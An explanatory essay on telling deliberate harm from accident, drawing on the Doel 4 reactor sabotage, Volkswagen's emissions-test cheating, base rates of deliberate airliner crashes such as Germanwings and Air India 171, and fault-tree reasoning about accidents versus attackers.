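The sabotage at Doel, near Antwerp, was done by hand and required only some knowledge of the plant. On 5 August 2014 someone opened a valve and drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of the fourth reactor. The valve was there so staff could empty the oil into an emergency tank during a fire. According to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, about 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes. The turbine seized and the reactor shut down automatically.

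No radioactive material escaped. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the station, and World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine* reports the regulator's view that the incident had not affected the safety of workers or the public.

Nobody had given an order to touch the valve at Doel, and the Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that whoever opened it had turned its sign round so that it still read "closed". A distracted worker might open the wrong valve, but turning the sign is hard to do by mistake. The investigators also learned of locks filled with glue and pumps that someone had shut down, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*.

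The reactor restarted on 19 December, after 136 days. Cost estimates vary, partly because some cover only the repairs, which were estimated early on at €30 million. BRF gives a total of nearly €140 million for repairs and lost output. The operator, Electrabel, had expected a higher total. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) mentions a possible loss of €40 million in income for every month of the shutdown, which would have come to about €180 million, not counting repairs.

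Federal prosecutors took over the case because terrorism was a possibility. They concluded that the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with access to the area. Police thought he might have had help, according to The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. One witness had seen an unknown white man in dark clothing and glasses or safety goggles, a description that could fit many people at a power station. No camera covered the valve, people could enter the area alone, and managers had not matched access cards closely to each person's job, so there were too many possible suspects. Prosecutors closed the file in 2022 without bringing anyone to trial, and the case was still unsolved when BRF returned to it in 2024.

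That year the energy expert Alex Polfliet published a book arguing that Doel had a wider security problem. Two employees had left for Syria to join Islamic State in 2012, two years before someone opened the valve, and the station reportedly dismissed about 60 people over security concerns in the months after the sabotage. BRF notes that this proves nothing and that nobody claimed responsibility. The dismissals, like the Navy's psychological profile of Clayton Hartwig, do not connect anyone to the act.

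Lax security made the sabotage easier and probably saved the saboteur from prison. Electrabel's *Doel 4* lists the measures the company took afterwards, including many more cameras, extra locks and stricter access controls. The company also barred anyone from being alone in the most important areas, a precaution that Three Mile Island had lacked in 1979. Electrabel's parent company, ENGIE, reconnected the reactor in October 2025 after an overhaul, to run for another ten years (ENGIE, 2025).

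### Not in my organisation

Doel is fairly typical of known nuclear sabotage. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) found that disgruntled workers had carried out many of the known incidents, and that insiders had committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the most spectacular act of sabotage, an insider set off explosives on top of a reactor vessel at Koeberg in South Africa in 1982, before the plant had started operating. The bomber was acting for the African National Congress against the apartheid government.

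Bunn and Sagan give several reasons why organisations are so bad at noticing insider threats. Managers assume the problem happens elsewhere, a belief their guide labels "not in my organisation". Managers also trust background checks too much, although someone can pass one and develop a grievance years later. They expect colleagues to report alarming behaviour, but colleagues may like the person, fear making a false accusation or suppose that someone else has already spoken up.

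Few nuclear cases are known, as CRDF Global's *The Enduring Need to Protect Nuclear Material from Insider Threats* points out, so researchers have also studied casinos, drug companies and the armed forces. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) includes the case of Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. During what Turner would have called an incubation period, Hasan's superiors knew of his extreme opinions and poor work but gave him favourable evaluations, and the army promoted him.

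These studies examine insiders who succeeded, so they cannot show how often similar warning signs lead to nothing. A manager who reported every resentful employee would mostly report people who would never damage anything. Requiring two people at a valve avoids this problem because it does not depend on knowing which employee is dangerous.

### Why sabotage has released so little radiation

No publicly known sabotage at a nuclear site has caused radiation harm close to Chernobyl's. The sabotage at Doel damaged a turbine, and the reactor at Koeberg was not yet running. Bunn and Sagan think that many nuclear saboteurs meant to send a message to management, not to spread radioactivity. Someone with that aim has good reason to choose a part of the plant where the damage will be expensive but contained. Luck and the plant's safeguards also matter, since a saboteur can misjudge the consequences,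 as the alleged saboteur at Bhopal supposedly did.

So far, careless organisations have done far more radiological harm than saboteurs. This is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because only two accidents at nuclear power stations, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have released very large amounts of radioactive material. If sabotage and carelessness were equally likely to cause such a release, there would still be a one in four chance that carelessness caused both.

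The list of known sabotage is also incomplete. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety problems through the IAEA and an industry association, but they had no comparable system for security when Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide in 2014. Governments hide both the attacks they suffer and those they carry out. Stuxnet went unnoticed for three years, and fast16 might have remained a mystery if nobody had uploaded a copy to a public website. Few cases reach a court, where lawyers could test the evidence.

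Some accidents are probably mistaken for sabotage. Parker (2014), in *Researcher finds greatest dangers to nuclear facilities are sabotage and theft*, describes a diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California that an insider "possibly" sabotaged in 2012. Without a culprit or a trial, a case like that can stay on researchers' lists of sabotage cases even if a maintenance mistake caused it. The missing relay at Davis-Besse could easily have been listed as sabotage too.

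Governments are unlikely to be hiding a second Chernobyl, however. Monitoring stations in Sweden detected the first one within two days, before the Soviet government announced it. A government could more easily hide a saboteur's role in a release than the release itself.

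## Volkswagen: deliberate cheating explained as a technical fault

The German carmaker Volkswagen disguised a fraud as a technical fault, much as the designers of Stuxnet disguised sabotage as mechanical trouble. Between 2009 and 2015 it sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted many times more on the road. When regulators asked why, the company gave them technical explanations for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat on the tests.

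Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested cars for them on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run while standing still. The driver follows the same published schedule of speeds for every car.

The test schedule never changed, so software could recognise it. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and admitted how its software worked in a statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. If the software detected a test, the car switched to a "dyno mode" that met the limit. Otherwise it ran in a "street mode" with much weaker pollution controls. Such software is a "defeat device" under American law.

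Full emissions controls would have made the cars harder to sell. Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, for example, developed a 3-litre engine that needed a urea solution to remove nitrogen oxides from its exhaust. Using enough of the solution on the road would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent services.

The cheating software also had a fault. In 2012 parts began to fail in some of the 2-litre cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start the cars in street mode and to check whether the steering wheel was turning, since drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test.

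### Three cars in California

European diesels were known to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned road tests from West Virginia University, but it was not looking for fraud. According to slides by one of the testers, Thiruvengadam (2019), the council wanted to show European legislators that diesels built for America's stricter limits could be clean.

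For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable equipment to three cars and drove them in California in the spring of 2013. They did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens. These were a Jetta and a Passat, and the third car was a BMW X5. The table gives each car's average emissions as a multiple of the limit, 0.043 grams per kilometre.

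| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard laboratory test | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City streets, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City streets, San Diego | 34 | 16 | – |
| City streets, San Francisco | – | 19 | 1.2 |

The testers also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, though they stayed below it when the car cruised steadily on flat stretches.

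These results were weaker evidence of cheating than they now look. Earlier tests in Europe had found that diesels emitted four to seven times the limit on average, and an honest manufacturer might tune a car for the official test and neglect other conditions. Thompson and colleagues suggested several innocent reasons why the Passat did so much worse than the BMW, including a catalyst that was too small and a setting that saved urea. Saving urea was close to Audi's real motive with the 3-litre engine, but Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusion about anyone's intentions.

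A broken part was a less likely explanation for the high emissions. The testers had scanned all three cars for fault codes and found none, and both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions because catalysts work badly when cold. The Jetta polluted more while burning soot out of its filter, but on the mountain road this added only 19% to its emissions.

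### A year of explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Engineers formed a task force, which told a senior manager in April how large the fines could be if regulators found the software. He and other managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate with regulators.

That October, Volkswagen's representatives told CARB that the causes included driving patterns and technical problems. In December the company announced a voluntary recall. Around this time, owners who brought in their cars also received a software update, which the company described as an improvement. The update contained the steering-wheel check, which made the defeat device more effective.

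CARB tested a recalled car in spring 2015 and found that it still polluted far too much on the road. CARB's engineers then ran one part of the standard laboratory test repeatedly. The emissions climbed, even though the catalyst was hot enough to work.

This result is very hard to explain as a fault. A small catalyst or a hilly road could account for high emissions outside the laboratory, but this car was on laboratory rollers, following a familiar pattern of speeds. The result makes sense if the full emissions controls were meant to run only for the length of a normal test. The failed recall also counted against Volkswagen, because a company that has found a real fault can usually show that its repair works.

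The regulators threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015 managers approved a script for keeping the software secret at the next day's meeting with CARB, but an employee disobeyed and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, though the manager who did so pretended he had only just found out.

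DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the software in all three generations of the 2-litre engine had a second set of instructions intended to run only during certification tests. Like Stuxnet's instructions for switching off alarms, these had no honest purpose, which ruled out an innocent explanation.

### A couple of software engineers

In October 2015 Michael Horn, head of Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that the defeat device was the work of "a couple of software engineers". In December Hans Dieter Pötsch, chairman of the supervisory board, described the affair as a chain of errors. Both accounts made the fraud sound more like an organisational failure.

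Volkswagen later admitted facts that contradict its technical explanations. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that the software, borrowed from Audi, was pure test-cheating and that they must not use it in its current form. That autumn, engineers objected to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again after a heated meeting in 2007. In 2012 engineers used a document to explain the software to two more managers, who each told them to destroy the document. One of those managers approved the steering-wheel check the following year and soon oversaw about 10,000 people.

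Functional stupidity explains little of this, because people did ask questions and managers understood the answers. Vaughan's normalisation of deviance fits a little better. Engineers who joined later found the software already in use, and each new generation of the engine made it seem more ordinary. But in August and September 2015, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of files after a company lawyer hinted that they should, and people who think their conduct is normal don't usually destroy the evidence of it.

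The secret lasted nine years, which weakens the argument that large conspiracies are implausible because somebody always talks. Somebody did eventually talk, but only after outsiders had measured the exhaust.

The company paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, and American courts sent two employees to prison. James Liang, an engineer who helped design the software, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, who dealt with the regulators, received seven years. In 2023 a Munich court gave Audi's former chief executive, Rupert Stadler, a suspended sentence for fraud. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison, and another man received two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences.

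The statement of facts concerns managers below Volkswagen's management board, so it does not show whether the board knew. Martin Winterkorn, chief executive until September 2015, has denied wrongdoing. His trial began in 2024 but stopped after he was hurt in an accident. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports that a trial of six more former executives and employees opened in Braunschweig in November 2026. Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal* reports that responsibility for the affair is still unsettled.

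### Deaths that nobody planned

In 2015 Steven Barrett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution from 482,000 of the American cars would cause about 59 early deaths, with a 95% range of 10 to 150. They used sales, mileage and road-test data to estimate the excess emissions, and an atmospheric model to estimate how much more fine dust and ozone people would breathe. Then they applied the death rates that medical studies associate with such exposure. The range is wide because each step is uncertain.

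Their central estimate is about one death for every 8,000 cars. Nobody can identify the victims, because the pollution slightly raised the risk of ordinary heart and lung disease for a very large number of people. The death toll outside America was probably much higher, since the software was reportedly in 11 million cars worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 2017 study by Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated 1,200 early deaths across Europe from Volkswagen's cars sold in Germany alone.

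There is no sign that anyone at Volkswagen wanted these deaths. Its managers wanted to sell diesels in America, a strategic goal for the company, but their engineers could not build one that both met the new limit and appealed to enough customers. Managers at NASA and TEPCO faced similar pressures of money and time, but they mostly argued that the danger was small or uncertain. Volkswagen's managers knew that their cars broke the limit and hid this from the regulator.

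The two explanations therefore apply to different parts of the same case. The deception was deliberate. The managers were reckless about the deaths if they thought about the health risk, and negligent if they did not. Someone who asked only whether Volkswagen meant to hurt people would correctly answer no but could easily miss the fraud.

The usual advice is to improve training and strengthen safety culture, which helps an organisation that wants to follow the rules. But Volkswagen was its regulator's adversary, and it used its skilled engineers and quality department to get round emissions tests.

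### The price of trust and the price of suspicion

For most of the period between the road tests and the admission, the regulators treated the excess emissions as a technical problem. The delay let Audi get approval for new 3-litre models that also had a defeat device. When CARB asked in early 2015 whether the 3-litre cars had the same problem, Audi's representatives said on 24 March that they did not, and CARB approved the new models the next day.

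A regulator who firmly presumed error would have lost much more by accepting the recall and ending the investigation. Volkswagen was preparing to sell another model year. Barrett and colleagues estimated that repairing all the 2-litre cars by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 early deaths, and nobody would have made those repairs without the discovery of the cheating.

The regulators also had reason to suspect cheating more strongly from the start than they seem to have done. Volkswagen had paid the EPA a small penalty in the 1970s over devices that switched off pollution controls. In 1998 seven makers of lorry engines settled American charges that their software did something similar. American rules later required road checks of heavy vehicles, but still did not require them for cars when Thompson and colleagues did their tests.

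Checking the cars' emissions would have been cheap. The university's award was about $69,000, or $23,000 a car, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). At that price, testing 500 models a year would cost about $11.6 million, and Volkswagen's criminal fine would have covered more than 200 years of such tests.

The greater harm from presuming fraud everywhere would come after the tests. Suppose that five in 100 diesel models contain cheating software, and that all five emit at least five times the limit on the road. If 40 honest models do so too, because their makers tuned them for the laboratory, a regulator who treats every such result as fraud will investigate the engineers behind 45 models and find no fraud in 40 of the cases. Such a regulator would have accused BMW because of its results on one mountain road. Honest manufacturers, like the fitter who forgot the valve,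 would also have less reason to report their problems.

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by varying the test, as CARB did when it caught Volkswagen. An unannounced route or an altered schedule reveals both badly designed catalysts and defeat devices, so the regulator doesn't have to decide beforehand which to look for.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that on 25 September 2015 the agency announced it would start screening cars for defeat devices. On 2 November it accused Volkswagen of using one in its 3-litre engines as well. Volkswagen denied this the same day, but Audi admitted it 17 days later.

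## Airline crashes: how often the cause is deliberate

Aviation offers the best available base rates for deliberate harm. Governments investigate almost every airliner crash, the wreckage usually contains recorders built to survive it, and airlines count their flights. The regulators who questioned Volkswagen, by contrast, had no figures for how often high emissions came from cheating.

### Accidents, bombs, missiles and pilots

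Flying has become much safer. International Airport Review reports that 44 people died in airliner accidents in 2017, 98% fewer than in 1972, the worst year on record. AirAdvisor's *Air Traffic Fatalities Statistics*, citing the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports that eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights killed 394 people on board in 2025. Deaths averaged 198 a year from 2021 to 2025.

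Before 2001, the most common deliberate act against airliners was hijacking. Hijackers made about 1,000 attempts between 1948 and 2001, but only about 1,060 people died in them. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* explains that most hijackers wanted the pilot to take them somewhere. They therefore needed the aircraft intact. Over roughly the same period, bombs or sabotage caused 42 crashes, and 76 aircraft were shot down.

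*Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides*, a review in the security magazine Intersec, counts 91 attempts to hijack, bomb or attack airliners since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The table adds missile strikes and crashes that pilots caused deliberately.

| Cause since 11 September 2001 | Deaths on board | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, bombs, arson and armed attack | 427 | 91 attempts, with all but two of the deaths in three events |
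| Missiles | 590 | Four passenger jets, in 2001, 2014, 2020 and 2024 |
| Deliberate acts by pilots | 183 | Two crashes, in 2013 and 2015 |
| Unexplained | 239 | Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, in 2014 |

Excluding the unexplained flight, deliberate acts caused 1,200 deaths in about 24 years, or 50 a year. Accidents have recently caused an average of 198 deaths a year, so deliberate acts account for about 20% of the combined total.

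Deliberate acts account for a much smaller share of crashes than of deaths. The table contains nine deliberate events with many deaths, about one every two and a half years, compared with eight fatal accidents in 2025 alone. On those figures, about one deadly event in 20 is deliberate. The two shares differ because a bomb or missile usually kills everyone on board, while many accidents have survivors or involve small aircraft. An investigator at a new wreck should start from the share of crashes rather than the share of deaths, because she wants to know what caused this crash.

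Both figures leave out people on the ground. The 2001 hijackers killed 246 passengers and crew and more than 2,700 other people, so counting only deaths on board badly understates the harm a deliberate act can do.

### How the lists treat disputed cases

Malaysian investigators could not determine why Flight 370 vanished with 239 people on board. The aviation publisher Flightglobal grouped it with the Malaysian airliner that a missile destroyed over Ukraine four months later. Travel Weekly reports Flightglobal's count for 2014 as 537 deaths on these two flights and 436 in accidents, which makes the deliberate share of deaths 55%. IATA counted Flight 370 as an accident, and doing the same in Flightglobal's count would cut the deliberate share to 31%.

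The Aviation Safety Network, which runs a large public database of crashes, includes deliberate acts under the label "unlawful interference". Creedy (2016) points out in *2016 was the second safest year to fly* that the network's totals for that year included suicide, sabotage and hijacking, which some other analysts leave out. The network seems to count an undecided case as an accident until someone shows otherwise. For example, its page on Air India 171 is titled *Accident Boeing 787-8 Dreamliner VT-ANB, Thursday 12 June 2025*, although it cites only a preliminary report. This default is sensible for a database, but it biases the deliberate share of crashes downwards.

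Some cases stay disputed after the investigation ends. When EgyptAir 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, killing 217 people, American investigators attributed it to a pilot's control inputs, while the Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. Lists of aviation crimes also have flaws. The US Federal Aviation Administration did not separate hijackings from failed attempts in its *1991 Criminal Acts Against Civil Aviation*, and it admitted in the 1998 edition that it could not always verify accounts of incidents.

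Missile strikes are also hard to classify, because a crew can fire deliberately but choose the wrong target. In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner after mistaking it for a hostile target. In the other three cases, too, the people firing were probably aiming at something else. The network classes the Azerbaijan Airlines crash of December 2024 as unlawful interference, while a chart on Voronoi lists it as an accident because it was a scheduled flight that crash-landed. Without the missile strikes, deliberate acts account for about 11% of deaths instead of 20%.

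### Why safer flying raises the deliberate share

Suppose that accidents cause crashes at rate *a* and deliberate acts cause them at rate *d*. Then:

deliberate share = d ÷ (a + d)

If there are nine accidental crashes and one deliberate crash for every 100 million flights, the deliberate share is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Suppose better engines and training cut accidents tenfold, to 0.9, while the rate of deliberate crashes, *d*, stays at 1. The deliberate share rises to 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%, even though deliberate crashes are no more frequent and flying is more than five times as safe. The prior odds that a crash was deliberate have risen from 1:9 to 10:9, so an investigator who presumes error will now start with the wrong presumption slightly more than half the time.

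So a presumption of error weakens as an organisation becomes safer, provided that it reduces accidents faster than it reduces attacks. The actual improvement over the past decade is more modest. IATA reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier. If *d* had stayed fixed, a deliberate share of 10% would have risen to about 15%.

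But *d* has changed over longer periods. Hijackers made about 19 attempts a year between 1948 and 2001, while Intersec's count of 91 attempts, which includes bombings and armed attacks, averages about four a year. Airlines also fly far more now, so the rate per flight has fallen even further. Because security and safety both improved, the share of crashes that are deliberate could have risen or fallen over the long run.

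Deliberate crashes are so rare that figures for short periods are unreliable. The Independent, citing the Dutch consultancy To70, reported that unlawful interference was the main cause of aviation deaths in both 2014 and 2015, but two years are too few to show a trend. At the table's average rate, about two years in three would have no deliberate event with many deaths, and roughly one in 18 would have two or more by chance. There were two in 2015, a bomb on a Russian airliner over Egypt and the Germanwings crash in the French Alps.

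### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. The French investigation authority, the BEA, classified the crash as a "deliberate flight into terrain", and its *Final Report* (2016) reconstructs it almost second by second.

The captain left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly during the descent, which took about ten minutes, and got no answer. Someone outside the cockpit used the buzzer and the interphone, then knocked, and finally struck the door violently, but the co-pilot kept it locked.

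The pilot's failure to answer fits either unconsciousness or a deliberate act, as does the steady breathing that the voice recorder picked up almost until the impact. But an unconscious pilot could not have changed the autopilot's target speed many times during the first four minutes of the descent, ending at the maximum. The data recorder showed no fault that could have contributed to the crash. On the outbound flight that morning, also while the captain was out of the cockpit, someone had set the altitude to 100 feet several times during a descent that controllers had authorised. This looks like practice and is very hard to explain as an accident.

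The crash also shows why *d* can stay the same while *a* falls. A warning system sounded a "pull up" alert to the co-pilot for the last 25 seconds. Such systems prevent accidents because most pilots who hear an alert want to avoid the ground. They do not stop a pilot who wants to crash, and neither do better weather forecasts or more reliable engines.

Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the Germanwings door was bulletproof. If both pilots were incapacitated, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code that would unlock the door after 15 seconds. Someone inside could prevent this by moving a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do so repeatedly. The lock protects against a hijacker who has forced the code out of a flight attendant, but on the Germanwings flight it let an insider keep the captain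 out.

The cockpit door, strengthened to keep hijackers out, had helped the Germanwings co-pilot lock out the captain, but this doesn't show that the door was a mistake. If strong doors have prevented even one attack on the scale of September 2001, they have saved about 20 times as many people as died on the Germanwings flight. Nobody can count the attacks they prevented, and most of the deaths in Intersec's total came from bombs and arson, which a cockpit door does not stop. A weaker lock would have made it easier for a locked-out captain to get back in, but also for a hijacker to enter. None of the BEA's eleven recommendations concerned the lock.

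Requiring two people in the cockpit at all times is a better answer because it guards against a rogue pilot without letting a hijacker in. Three Mile Island lacked a similar two-man rule. Europe's aviation safety agency recommended the cockpit rule within days of the crash but later let airlines decide. The rule's weakness is that it puts another person, usually a flight attendant, behind the locked door with a pilot.

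The organisations around the co-pilot had weaknesses too. He had been treated for severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would lapse if the depression returned. From December 2014 he consulted several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but neither he nor the doctors told the aviation authorities. The BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance for lost future income.

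The system relied on pilots to report their own illness but penalised those who did. The BEA therefore recommended support programmes, measures to reduce the financial loss, and clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality. These would help the many pilots with depression who pose no danger, and might occasionally identify a dangerous pilot.

Aviation also has a procedure for when investigators come to suspect that a crash was deliberate. When the BEA suspected unlawful interference, European rules required it to pass its evidence to the judicial authorities immediately. It could still continue its own inquiry, which revealed the weaknesses in medical reporting.

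### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed into a medical college hostel just after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to the *Preliminary Report* (2025) by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the aircraft reached its highest speed three seconds after leaving the ground, and immediately afterwards the switches that control fuel to the two engines went from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. Both engines then lost power.

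On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The bureau paraphrased this exchange without identifying the speakers. The first switch returned to "run" about ten seconds after the cutoff and the second four seconds later. Both engines relit, but the aircraft was too low for them to recover in time. The Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stressed that the preliminary report contained no conclusion about the cause.

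People have publicly argued for both a technical fault and a deliberate act. Those who suspect a fault can point to a 2018 FAA bulletin warning that the locking feature on similar switches had been disengaged on some Boeing 737s. Air India had not made the suggested inspections, because they were optional. The bureau found no record of a defect in this aircraft's fuel switches since 2023. *Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reports that India's pilots' federation asked the Supreme Court to have an American firm's findings considered.

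The argument for a deliberate act rests largely on an early assessment by American officials, which Reuters reported in 2025. That assessment is not a finding of the investigation, and the bureau replied at the time that it was too early for definite conclusions. The head of the FAA also said in July 2025 that he was very confident the fuel control unit had not had a mechanical problem, according to *Indien* (2026), an article on the German site aero.de. His agency had certified the aircraft, so it had a stake in the question.

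The latest official result on the switches came in July 2026, when a minister told parliament that a detailed examination of the fuel control switch, including the notches that hold it in place, had found no abnormality (Mehta, *Air India AI-171 Crash*). Engineers were still inspecting the whole module that contains the switches. The finding on the switch makes a worn or broken lock less likely but does not explain why the switches moved.

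That month the bureau told the Supreme Court that it had also commissioned a psychological autopsy, an assessment of a dead person's state of mind, but did not say whom it covered. The Navy's profile of Clayton Hartwig is a warning against using such evidence to decide whether someone committed an act. The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) adds that, according to the bureau, media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". Premature accusations can therefore make it harder to gather the evidence that might confirm or refute them.

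Mehta reports in *Air India AI 171 Crash* that the government asked the court on 18 November 2026 for another two to three weeks to release the final report. The petitioners, who include the captain's father, want an independent inquiry. Their lawyer objected that three of the five investigators came from India's aviation regulator. Investigators have established that the switches moved and that the engines lost power as a result, but they have not published a finding about who or what moved the switches.

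A 1-in-20 chance that a crash was deliberate is a reasonable starting point before investigators read the flight recorders. It is little help in a crash where both fuel switches moved just after take-off, because such crashes are very rare and nobody has a reliable base rate for them.

### Reactors, laboratories and software

The share formula applies to any technology, but aviation's numbers do not. A pilot can destroy an aircraft within minutes using the ordinary controls. At a well-designed reactor, automatic shutdown and a containment building limit the harm a careless or malicious operator can do, so improving these safeguards reduces both *a* and *d*. Airliners also attract terrorists who want hostages or publicity, and their attacks are weak evidence of how likely a technician is to tamper with a valve.

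Laboratories have nothing like a flight recorder. If a dangerous microbe escapes, the first patient may fall ill days or weeks later, when nobody remembers who handled the microbe, and doctors may mistake the outbreak for a natural one. Nobody publishes a worldwide count of hours worked with dangerous microbes, so even a complete list of escapes would not be enough to calculate an escape rate per hour worked.

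A hijacker risks his life or freedom on each attempt, while someone attacking a computer system can try thousands of times from another country and adjust to whatever stops him. Companies also investigate many software failures privately, if at all. Aviation's figure of one in 20 could be far too low for software connected to the internet and too high for a program that no outsider can reach.

The deliberate share is hard to estimate for reactors because Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only very large releases in about 20,000 reactor-years, and neither was deliberate. A common statistical rule is that if something has never happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Deliberate releases could therefore occur as often as three times in 20,000 reactor-years, compared with two observed accidents. The deliberate share could then be anywhere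 from zero to 60% (three out of five).

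## Forecasting accidents and attacks

Past frequencies predict accidents fairly well as long as the equipment and its users stay much the same. They predict attacks less well, because an attacker can study the defences and choose a way round them. Engineers and security specialists therefore forecast differently, and since the attacks of 2001 they have argued about whether the engineers' methods work for terrorism.

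### Three safeguards and one mechanic

Engineers forecast disasters at well-protected plants by counting the failures of individual parts and calculating how often these would coincide, because the disasters themselves are too rare to forecast by counting. They often use a fault tree, a diagram with the disaster at the top and branches leading down to its possible causes.

Suppose the owners of the invented chemical plant rebuild it with three safeguards: a new relief valve, a switch that cuts off the supply of chemicals, and an emergency tank of cooling water. If the normal cooling fails, any one of these can save the vessel. Each of them fails once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is:

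1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

If the cooling fails once every ten years, the vessel should burst about once in ten million years.

But suppose that one mechanic adjusts all three safeguards with the same faulty gauge. This is a common-cause failure, and if it disables all three once in 1,000 demands, the engineer has to add it to the tree as a separate branch:

1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000

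The vessel will now burst about once in 10,000 years, a thousand times as often as before. But the gauge causes only a tenth of each safeguard's failures, so the problem might not show up in the separate records for the valve, the switch and the tank. Adding a fourth safeguard would hardly help if the same mechanic adjusted it, so it would be much better to have a second mechanic adjust some of the safeguards with a different gauge.

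To find common causes, engineers look for things that several safeguards share, such as a design, a maintenance crew or a location. The closed valves at Three Mile Island had been part of the same test, and most of Fukushima's generators stood where one wave could flood them. Estimating how often such failures happen is harder, because they are so rare that nuclear organisations in several countries pool their records, in a project that Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) describe in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found that common-cause failures often contribute substantially to the risk from a fault at a plant, but its staff warn that analysts can overestimate them.

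A fault tree can also be wrong because an engineer left something out. One drawn from Chernobyl's design documents would have listed the shutdown system as a safeguard, not as a possible cause of an explosion.

Still, engineers can check forecasts of this kind against events and improve them. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the US government's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes close to the state of the art. Researchers test such models on past disasters and know their main limitations, though an estimate may still be wrong by a factor of three to ten, or more. Defences can change flood risk a little by changing how people behave, since people build more houses behind a levee they trust, but floods do not target weak points in the defences as attackers can.

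### Murphy's computer and Satan's

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes the difference between accidents and attacks in computer security. Most programmers work on what the paper calls Murphy's computer, where anything that can go wrong eventually will. A programmer who designs messages for a network under an enemy's control is programming Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

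One of their examples is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its main computer was busy. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not link it to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with a stranger's, typed in his own PIN and withdrew the stranger's money. A scratched card would almost never have produced another customer's valid account number, so the bank could have run the machines for years without an accident exposing the flaw.

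Skilled designers miss such flaws too. Needham helped design a way for two people to confirm each other's identity over a network, whose core was only three messages long. Seventeen years later, a researcher noticed that someone in the middle could pass messages along and impersonate one person to the other. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing two grandmasters by post and sending each one's moves to the other. The solution was to put the names in the messages.

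An attacker like this makes the fault tree's calculation unreliable. The three safeguards at the chemical plant fail together once in a million demands only if their failures are independent, and a saboteur can disable all three on the same night. He acts as a common cause of failure, and he deliberately looks for anything the safeguards share.

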